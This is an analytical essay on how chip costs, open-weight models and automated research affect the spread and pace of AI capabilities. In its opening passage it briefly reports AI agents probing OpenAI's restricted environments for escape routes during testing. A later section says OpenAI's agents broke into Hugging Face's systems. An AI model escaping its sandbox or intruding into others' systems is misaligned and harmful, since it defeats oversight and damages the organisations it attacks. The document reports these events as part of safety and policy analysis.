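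OpenAI also used some of its compute for safety. According to Heath, its expanded monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computation as running the monitored models. The Straits Times reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted environments and found unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. A pause spent this way can improve safety even though some hardware builds up in the meantime.

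These pauses ended within weeks, unlike the bans that Heninger expected to become permanent. A company can resume training when its managers are satisfied, without repealing a law, and it still has its staff, investors and chip orders. A voluntary pause may therefore be more likely than a government ban to end in a quick restart, but it is also likely to be too short for much of an overhang to build up.

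## Does cheaper computation put dangerous AI in more hands?

Cheaper chips let more people build and run AI at any given level of capability, including dangerous levels. But better software has cut the cost faster than better chips have, and anyone who downloads a finished model doesn't have to pay to train it. Cheaper chips also help the richest developers, who can use them to build systems that nobody else can afford yet.

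### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe these effects with a simple model:

**performance = *a*(*h*(money spent on training))**

The function *h* converts money into FLOP, and it improves as chips get cheaper. The function *a* converts FLOP into performance, and it improves as algorithms get better. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect), and every developer gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect).

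Image recognition shows how large the access effect can be. Training a network to classify 93 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task about every nine months. At these rates, over four years, chips would have cut the cost by a factor of 4 and algorithms by a factor of 40. The combined factor of 160 is close to the actual factor of at least 200. On a logarithmic scale, chips accounted for only about a quarter of the fall.

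The performance effect lets the leaders reach new capabilities while others catch up. Suppose one developer spends 100 times as much as another. If price-performance doubles, both get twice as much computation, and the bigger spender still has 100 times as much. It will reach each new capability first, including the dangerous ones. Cheaper chips shorten the other developer's delay, but they don't by themselves change who is ahead.

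The leaders' advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra computation now barely improves them. Some dangerous skills may have a similar ceiling. Once many people have a model capable of serious harm, the leaders' better model helps only if they can use it to prevent that harm.

### The falling cost of a training run

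Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run that produces a dangerous capability. The table shows what the same result would cost in later years if chips improve by 49 per cent a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three a year.

| What improves | Cost after three years | Time until the cost is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | $30 million | 11.5 years |
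| Algorithms only | $3.7 million | 4.2 years |
| Both | $1.1 million | 3.1 years |

Improvements in chips account for 27 per cent of the combined fall, again on a logarithmic scale. If chips stopped improving, a developer with $1 million would have to wait about 13 months longer. If their price-performance doubled every 10 months instead of every 21, the wait would be about eight months shorter.

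How much of the fall in cost comes from chips rather than software depends on the estimates used. If methods and data improve 1.57-fold a year, as Patel and Han estimate, chips account for nearly half of the fall. But if chips improve at the slower long-run rate of about 30 per cent a year, which Epoch AI also uses, they alone would cut the cost only to $46 million. The transformer experiments described earlier suggest that small developers gain less from new algorithms than large ones do, which would make cheap chips relatively more important to small developers.

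Better chips may also spread more evenly than better algorithms. Leading developers increasingly keep their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders can't use a secret method until someone leaks or rediscovers it, whereas Nvidia sells its chips to many customers. However, Google and Amazon get some of their hardware more cheaply than outsiders because they design it themselves.

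The costs in the table leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. A newcomer that copies known methods can skip many of the experiments, but it still needs people who can keep a large training run working.

### The price of using a model

Most people use models that someone else trained, so the price of running a model matters more to them than the price of training one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked this price from April 2024 to late 2025. They took the number of tokens each model used on a test, multiplied it by the lowest price that any company charged, and fitted this formula:

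**log(price) = constant + *b* × rescaled test score + *c* × time**

Here *c* measures how fast the price changes for a given score. For the models that offered the best value on difficult science and maths questions, the price fell five- to tenfold a year. Cottier and colleagues had earlier found that prices fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, but they used the price per token. Newer models often write many more tokens to answer the same question, so the price per answer falls more slowly.

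Part of the fall in price may come from lower profit margins. To separate this from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They divided the fall in price by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year from better algorithms. If chips improve by 49 per cent a year, they would account for 17 to 25 per cent of the five- to tenfold fall.

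The price fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest science scores, but only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. Hardware progress alone could explain about three-quarters of the slower fall, so it may matter more for modest capabilities than for new ones. The data on software engineering were too sparse to establish any progress.

Getting the best available result has not become cheaper. Running a whole benchmark on new models cost as much as before or more, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Users save a lot of money only if they are content with last year's performance.

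### Models anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't withdraw the model or monitor how people use it. Users can also retrain the model, often easily, so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

Open-weight models now catch up with the best closed models within months. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open-weight model took over a year to match GPT-4, but the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came out only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI put the average lag on its index of general capabilities at three months in October 2025, and later estimated an average of four months since January 2026.

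Better chips explain little of this catching up. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about the same as Grok 4, which came out less than seven months earlier. Kimi's training took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/86 of Grok 4's. At $2 an hour for an H100, Kimi's training would cost about $8 million and Grok 4's about $700 million. Chips would have become only about a quarter more cost-effective in that time.

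The comparison probably exaggerates how fast costs fall. Epoch marks its compute figure for Grok 4 as speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher, using an estimated one-eighth of the compute. Moonshot may also have benefited from text that larger models generated, in which case someone else paid part of the cost.

Cheaper chips still let more companies afford to train a model like this, and only one of them has to publish it for it to spread. Suppose each capable developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of publishing a given dangerous model. The chance that at least one publishes it is 27 per cent with three developers and 65 per cent with ten. This is the strongest reason to think that lower training costs increase the danger even when most developers are careful.

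### Open models and hacking

The lag matters most for skills that can do damage. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on computer security. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

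On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so these results don't show how well the models would do against a well-protected company. But AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

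Other tests found large differences in skill between open and closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's later Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. These findings are compatible with a lag of a few months, because closed models improved a great deal in that time. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had ever measured, and it warns that its figures can't be used to predict how soon open models will match them.

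Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. That is longer than the lag for general capability, but the two lags were measured with different tests, so the difference may not mean much.

Using such a model is already cheap. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less successful. If chips became half as expensive, an attacker using GLM-5.2 would save at most $23 per attempt. That would hardly matter to someone attacking a single target, but it could matter to a group attacking thousands.

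### Running AI on a gaming card

People who run a model on their own computer don't depend on a cloud company that might monitor them or cut them off. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best AI from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

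Most of this progress came from better models rather than better cards. Epoch's data include two models with about 32 billion parameters, so a card with enough memory for one would have enough for the other. Qwen2.5 32B, from September 2024, answered 47 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from July 2025, answered 74 per cent, close to the 75 per cent that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier. However, EXAONE writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it needs more computation per question, and a faster card shortens the wait.

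Memory limits what these cards can run. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, enough for about 60 billion parameters if each takes 4 bits and little else is stored in memory. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. In a talk reported by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a future model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on this card by late 2027. If he is right, anyone with a good gaming computer could by then run a model with roughly the hacking skills that AISI measured in GLM-5.2. His forecast depends on models becoming more efficient, since the card would be the same one sold today.

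### Do the leaders stay ahead?

New capabilities still appear first at a few companies with very large clusters. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their computing power faster than the world as a whole. In Epoch's simple illustration, if the two companies started with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years.

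Such growth takes enormous sums. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud and internet companies will make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Cheaper chips don't let a small developer keep up. At the rates in the earlier table, the cost of a given result falls 3.5-fold in ten months. If the cost of frontier training runs grows by that factor each year, each year's new capabilities will take ten months longer than the previous year's to reach a developer with a fixed budget.

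Higher spending, rather than cheaper chips, therefore concentrates the newest capabilities in a few companies. Cheaper chips spread older capabilities by making them affordable to more people. If the leading companies' budgets stopped growing, they would still get new capabilities first, but the wait for everyone else would stop getting longer.

A lead also gives developers time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their best models to find and fix security holes before weaker models can exploit them. Even when better models no longer help, the leaders can run far more copies than their competitors. But faster chip progress could shorten the time they have. If cost alone determined a six-month lag, and chips' price-performance doubled every 10 months instead of every 21, the lag would shrink to under five months.

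Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A criminal group can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't replace its computer systems that quickly.

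### When attack is easier than defence

Giving defenders a better model may not be enough, because attackers can exploit a security hole after programmers publish a fix but before users receive it. The fix itself reveals where the hole is. In a test that Epoch AI reported in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A stronger model could help defenders find holes earlier, but someone would still have to deliver the updates faster.

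Biology may favour attackers even more. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model. Testing and manufacturing a medicine can also take much longer than designing it. And some of the relevant models need little computation to train. AlphaFold, an early system for predicting protein shapes, used about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Slower chip progress would do little to keep models of that size out of reach, so Pilz and colleagues look to other barriers, such as controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

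Defence can also fail for legal or commercial reasons. A security system may need access to private networks and permission to act without human approval, which creates other risks. Companies may not develop such systems unless governments pay for them.

If nobody can reliably control a certain kind of AI, a stronger version is unlikely to be a good defence against it. Leading developers might recognise the danger and refuse to build it, but falling costs would eventually let less careful developers do so. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect a joint pause by the leaders to work only while few others can build the same kind of system. A longer pause might need worldwide agreement and strict oversight of computing resources, and they doubt that even these measures would fully stop the spread.

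## Can AI speed up the hardware it runs on?

AI already helps engineers design chips and helps existing chips do more computation, but the known gains are small. They could become much larger if AI takes over most of the research, because extra research has led to more improvement in chips than in the other industries economists have compared. Manufacturing would still slow progress, since a better design has little effect until factories have made many chips that use it.

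### Three feedback loops

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine much cleverer than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide this idea into three feedback loops, according to what AI improves:

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Possible growth before physical limits |
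|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new model | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | Does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC | About a year to make as many new chips as already exist | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

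Some software improvements take only weeks, because developers can add them to a finished model. The delay for chips is probably longer than the table suggests. Davidson and colleagues assume that factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but a silicon wafer typically spends about three months in an advanced factory, and engineers then have to test and install the chips. Developing a new manufacturing process to make transistors smaller takes several years.

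Better chips also raise total computing capacity only gradually. Suppose AI designs a chip twice as fast as current ones, and factories make as many chips in a year as already exist. Capacity would double over the year with the old design and triple with the new one, so the new design would give only 50 per cent more capacity than the old one by the end of the year. In that time, a developer could train four new models, each using what it had learned from the last.

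The estimates of possible growth are very rough. At the recent rate of 49 per cent a year, a million-fold improvement in chips would take about 35 years. AI would also have to invent a different kind of chip, because current types might allow only a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first. AI companies can use their own researchers' work as training data, and computers can check many of the results. Chip engineers mostly work for other companies, learn much of their trade from senior colleagues, and have to test their ideas on physical equipment. Factory work would come last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

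A hardware loop would therefore give people more warning than a software loop and involve more companies and countries. A software explosion could happen inside a single American company. An explosion that needed better chips would also involve firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that needed many more factories might favour China and the Gulf states.

### AI in chip design today

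Computers have helped to design computers for decades. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites an existing feedback loop in which better chips power better chip-design tools. AI doing a growing share of the engineers' own work would be new.

The best-known example is AlphaChip, Google's system for deciding where to put the blocks of memory and logic on a chip. A good layout keeps the wires short, which saves energy and time. AlphaChip places the blocks one by one and learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards layouts with short, uncrowded wires. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

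Other researchers disputed this. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the method and found that commercial software and an older technique called simulated annealing often did better. Google's researchers replied that the critics had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had used far less computation. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, investigated it, let it stand and added further information in 2024.

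Google has used AlphaChip on several generations of its TPUs. It reported that on the TPU v6e, AlphaChip laid out 25 blocks with wires about 6 per cent shorter than in the human experts' layouts. The comparison is Google's own and doesn't show whether AlphaChip beats the best rival software. Layout is only one of many things that affect a chip's speed, so making the wires 6 per cent shorter doesn't make the chip 6 per cent faster.

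Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, works on a wider range of problems. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the system builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found some unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Google's engineers checked the simpler circuit and accepted it, although DeepMind acknowledged that ordinary design software found the same improvement at a later stage.

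AlphaEvolve's larger gains came from software for existing chips. A kernel is a small program that tells a chip how to carry out an operation such as matrix multiplication, and AlphaEvolve sped up one of the kernels used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 per cent, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5 per cent of that time. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Google could use these improvements immediately, without making new chips.

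So far, the public results show AI improving parts of a chip or program that people had designed. These gains are small compared with the improvement in chips' performance per dollar, which has been 49 per cent a year. Investors expect much more, and in January 2026 they valued Ricursive Intelligence, a company that aims to automate chip design, at $4 billion. Two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded the company.

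### What does extra chip research achieve?

Whether a hardware loop would speed up depends on how much progress chip makers get from additional research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured this for Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of about 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

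Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. (Bloom and colleagues give this as 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously, which is about 41 per cent from one year to the next.) Keeping up the same rate of growth therefore took 18 times as many researchers, which means ideas had become much harder to find.

Yet the total return on research was very high. An 18-fold increase is about 4.2 doublings, and 43 years of Moore's law is about 21.5, so:

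**doublings of transistor count per doubling of research effort ≈ 21.5 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 5**

Other ways of counting the industry's research give an 8-fold to 26-fold increase in effort, or between 4.6 and 7 doublings of transistor count for each doubling of research. Bloom and colleagues describe the relationship with this formula:

**growth rate = constant × researchers ÷ (transistor count)^*β***

The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is about 0.2 for chips and more than 3 for the economy as a whole. The value for chips is the lowest among the cases studied in which research productivity fell. The formula implies that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have grown about 1,000-fold by 2014 instead of about 3 million-fold.

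Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that chips with twice the performance can run twice as many AI researchers. Twice as many researchers would double the growth rate, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas would divide it by 2^0.2. Each doubling of performance would then multiply the growth rate by:

**2^(1 − 0.2) ≈ 1.74**

Each doubling would take 57 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took two years, the second would take about 14 months and the third about 8. This shows why diminishing returns alone might not stop the doublings from getting faster, though delays in making and installing chips soon would.

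Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, make a similar calculation for computing speed per dollar. They define *r* as the number of times output doubles for each doubling of total research effort, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Their starting estimate of about 5 counts laboratories and equipment as well as people, so they reduce it to 3 by assuming that thinking accounts for 60 per cent of the research effort. They then double it to 6, because better chips also allow more capable models, and lower it to 4, because the easiest improvements come first.

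Chips may also be close to the limits of current technology, so the researchers put the chance that the chip technology loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at only about 65 per cent. For software, they estimate an *r* of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and a chance of about 50 per cent. For chip production, they put the chance at about 80 per cent, since twice as many robots can build twice as many factories. All three estimates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the researchers describe their work as a rough note.

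The historical returns are a weaker guide to automated research than these figures suggest. Bloom and colleagues counted transistors, not the price-performance of AI chips. They also studied research that grew over four decades, and they warn that doubling it within a single year might cause more duplication and bring in less talented people. Adding AI researchers wouldn't lower the level of talent in the same way, but a million copies of one model might well produce the same ideas. As a check, Bloom and colleagues tried raising research effort to the power of three-quarters. Under that assumption, ten times the research would have the effect of only 5.6 times as much.

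Chip research also depends on physical experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that cheap AI labour will do more to speed up fields that rely on reasoning or simulation than fields that depend on slow, expensive experiments. AI could try out thousands of circuit designs in simulation, but someone has to make real wafers to test a new material or a new way of printing transistors. The high returns are therefore good evidence that a hardware loop could become powerful over a decade, but much weaker evidence that it would be fast in its first year or two.

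### Can AI researchers do without more compute?

Whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold up the software loop depends on how easily labour can replace compute.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*. If *σ* is 0, every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, and extra researchers without it achieve nothing. The higher *σ* is, the more easily extra thought can make up for missing experiments. A common formula is:

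**research effort = (⅓ × labour^*ρ* + ⅔ × compute^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ***

Here labour and compute both start at 1, and the weights are based on the assumption that researchers account for a third of the cost. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed, and how much more research the company would get if it then doubled its compute.

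| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Further gain from doubling compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.5× | 100% |
| 1 | 10× | 59% |
| 2.6 | about 175× | 2% |

In the first two rows, compute is almost the only limit on research, so a company with a thousand times as many researchers would still have to wait for chips. In the last row, chips would barely limit that company's research.

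The available estimates don't rule out either extreme. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on the staff, wages and computing costs of four AI companies. Its basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6. But the largest models kept growing over the period, so an experiment at a realistic scale needed more and more compute. Allowing for this lowered the estimate to about zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls these findings inconclusive.

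Forethought expects companies to find ways around the shortage. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so a fixed number of chips could run more experiments each year. This would help less with methods whose benefits appear only in large training runs, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found such methods because compute was growing quickly. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs. This is plausible, but nobody knows how good those methods would be.

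Software research could also slow down for reasons that more chips wouldn't fix. One is Sandberg's point that some research has to be done in sequence, which Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies to automated research. Another is diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 2026 experiment, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so they may not be typical.

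If compute turns out to be the main limit, hardware affects AI progress more than the earlier estimates imply. In the extreme case where software progress depended entirely on compute growth, the share of AI progress that comes from cheaper chips would rise from about 15 to about 24 per cent. The supply of chips would then also limit the speed of automated research.

### Is AI progress already feeding on itself?

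In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback from AI to AI research was "not currently strong enough" to keep progress accelerating by itself. They asked whether AI would improve faster and faster if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. It would if:

**return on research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of software progress > 1**

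Capability here means a score on Epoch AI's index. For the first term, they estimate that software efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year, so a 1 per cent increase in effort eventually makes software about 1 per cent more efficient. For the last term, they estimate that making software 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds 6.5 points to the index.

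The middle term therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. If a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by 15 per cent, the resulting improvement in software adds roughly another point, and the process sustains itself. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the process to sustain itself, Anthropic would have needed to get about 15 per cent more research done by switching to Opus 4.8.

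Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive in 2026, up from little or no effect in early 2025. Over that time, Anthropic's best models gained about 16 points, so productivity rose by about 9 per cent, compounded, for each point. At that rate, each point gained helps produce a little over half of another. AI would amplify progress from other sources, but without them the gains would shrink towards zero.

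The true figure could be much lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, or 2 to 4 per cent a point. And a researcher who works four times as fast doesn't get four times as much research done if experiments take as long as before. If labour is a third of research effort and the elasticity of substitution is 1, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total effort by 1.6, or about 3 per cent a point.

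Other assumptions give the opposite result. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, and research effort still grows threefold, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. The 9 per cent is also an average over 16 points. If the whole gain in productivity came from the last eight, the recent rate would be about 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their conclusion is reasonable on present evidence, but a few better measurements could change it.

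The calculation also leaves out hardware. Even if AI designs no chips, more capable AI earns more money and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips, and these make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is already operating within AI companies, though they expect it to be slower than the software loop.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic loop together with technological feedback between fields of research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other fields, growth becomes infinite within six years. That can't literally happen, but it means the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The two studies are compatible, because Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI helps enough to start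 the process, while the simulation begins after AI has taken over software research.

Growth in compute could also stop for political reasons. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If software research needs more compute to continue, cancellations like these would slow it even after AI could do all the thinking.

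## Is it worse to speed up chips than algorithms, and can chips be slowed?

Faster chips are probably no more dangerous than faster algorithms that improve AI by the same amount. Algorithms take effect sooner, outsiders often can't see them, and nobody can take them back. Chip progress is also easier to slow, because very few companies can make advanced chips. But governments have mostly used this bottleneck to control who gets good chips, and no major government has tried to slow chip progress for everyone.

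### Chips, algorithms and spending

Bostrom's argument compares hardware with technology in general. But AI developers can also get more effective compute from better algorithms or larger budgets, and if chips improved more slowly they might rely more on those. The three differ in ways that matter for safety:

| | Faster chips | Better algorithms | More spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Years of development, then a year or more of production | Weeks to months | Months for rented chips, years for new data centres |
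| Visible to outsiders | Mostly | Often not | Partly |
| Reversible | Only as old chips wear out | Hardly | Yes, apart from chips already bought |
| Who else gains | Anyone who can buy the chips | Anyone who learns the method | Few others at first |
| Uses outside AI | Many | Few | Few |

A better algorithm can run on every existing chip, while better chips raise total capacity only gradually. This difference is smaller than usual during the current building boom, because capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so roughly 70 per cent of it is less than a year old. If all new chips were suddenly twice as fast, capacity would grow 5.6-fold in a year, giving developers 70 per cent more than they would otherwise have had. But engineers would have worked on the new chip for years, and its maker would probably have announced it long before delivery.

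Outsiders can track chips through published specifications, sales figures and factory construction. They can track spending through company accounts and data centre construction, but they can't see how a company divides its chips between projects. An algorithm can stay secret inside one company until a new model shows that something has changed. Once the algorithm leaks, copying it costs almost nothing.

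Chips also contribute less to AI progress than algorithms or spending, accounting for about 15 per cent of it if algorithms improve threefold a year. If AI is ten years away, speeding up either algorithmic progress or spending growth by a tenth would bring it forward by about five months, but the same speed-up in chip progress would bring it forward by less than two.

### Do faster chips undo attempts to steer AI?

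Faster chips help almost any AI method, so gains in hardware can outlast the methods that first used them. Researchers spent years improving LSTMs, and much of that work lost its value when developers switched to transformers. Faster matrix arithmetic helped both designs, and it will probably help whatever comes next.

Faster hardware could make it harder to steer AI research towards safer methods. In *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017), the software engineer Jeff Kaufman reports the views of an unnamed researcher at a large industry laboratory, who thought hardware and data were almost the only limits on machine learning. The researcher believed that people in the mid-1950s, given the hardware and data of 2017, would have needed only ten to twenty years to reach the AI of 2017. The researcher also thought that a neglected line of research catches up within a few years, because faster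 hardware soon makes new discoveries in it easy.

Suppose a foundation pays for five years of work on a kind of AI that people can understand, while a less transparent kind gets little funding. If chips become 49 per cent more cost-effective each year, they will be seven times as cost-effective by the end, and researchers will be able to run many experiments on the less transparent kind that they couldn't afford before. If that kind then catches up quickly, the foundation's funding will have changed very little.

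Kaufman points out that this depends on how many of the best research directions people already pursue. If they pursue most of them, they will soon notice when a neglected one becomes promising. If they pursue only a few, a promising direction may stay neglected, and funding a safer method could make a lasting difference.

The history of neural networks partly supports the researcher's argument, since the field neglected them for decades and they caught up within a few years of getting GPUs. But today's chips don't help every method equally. Capsule networks, Hooker's example, ran badly on GPUs, so better GPUs would have left them further behind. Specialised chips may therefore cause the opposite problem, where a safer method never catches up because the hardware suits a competing one. Larger budgets can also help a neglected method catch up, so the researcher's argument is more a reason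 to worry about cheap computation in general than about chips.

The case that speeding up chips is especially risky is stronger when chips are compared with most other technologies than with algorithms. Gains from chips last longer than gains from algorithms and apply to more methods, but chips have recently contributed less to the speed of AI progress and to the falling cost of building capable models. Chips and algorithms also make each other more dangerous. A large stock of chips lets developers exploit a new algorithm immediately, so the risk from faster chips depends on what happens to algorithms.

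### Few companies make advanced chips

Chip making is concentrated partly because of the physics of light. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon, and the smallest feature they can print in one pass is roughly:

**smallest feature ≈ *k* × wavelength ÷ aperture**

The aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens system can focus. The factor *k* depends on the printing process and is about 0.3 in advanced factories. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, so they can print features of about 43 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines have an aperture of only 0.33, but their wavelength is 13.5 nanometres, so they can print features of about 12 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of EUV machines and also makes most DUV machines.

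A factory without EUV machines can still make finer patterns by printing the same layer several times and shifting the pattern slightly each time. Each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes AI processors for Huawei with DUV machines. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026), industry insiders estimate that only about 40 per cent of chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. Even if a wafer cost the same to process, each working chip would cost twice as much. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, says Chinese manufacturers can't shrink their transistors any further with the tools they have.

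Other stages are almost as concentrated. Only Samsung and Intel have factories comparable to TSMC's. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. A few governments, mainly those of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, could therefore control most of the world's supply of advanced chips if they agreed to.

### Could regulating factories slow Moore's law?

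In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that governments could also slow the rate at which chips improve by withdrawing research subsidies, regulating new factories or penalising companies that build them. He was originally concerned with brain emulation rather than today's AI. He reasoned that emulation needs more computing power than AI written from scratch might, so slower chips would make emulation less likely to come first. He leaves open whether that would be good and asks only whether it could be done.

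His main evidence is the cost of factories. A new one cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and in 2015 TSMC planned one costing over $26 billion. Most companies gave up, so while twenty manufacturers could make 130-nanometre chips, only five could make chips at 20 to 22 nanometres.

Gwern considers the objection that regulation would just drive production into smaller factories that governments couldn't easily watch. He replies that small factories couldn't compete, because manufacturers get better and cheaper the more they make. Economists call this an experience curve:

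**cost per unit = first cost × (total output so far)^(−*b*)**

If *b* is 0.32, for example, costs fall by a fifth each time total output doubles. Spreading production among many small factories would itself slow progress, because each would spend almost as much on equipment as a large factory and its costs would fall more slowly.

The argument about scale is convincing for the most advanced chips. Gwern's suggestion that a factory might cost over $100 billion by the 2020s or 2030s looks less likely, since his own figure for a TSMC process due in 2028 is just over $32 billion, not much more than the cost of factories planned in 2015.

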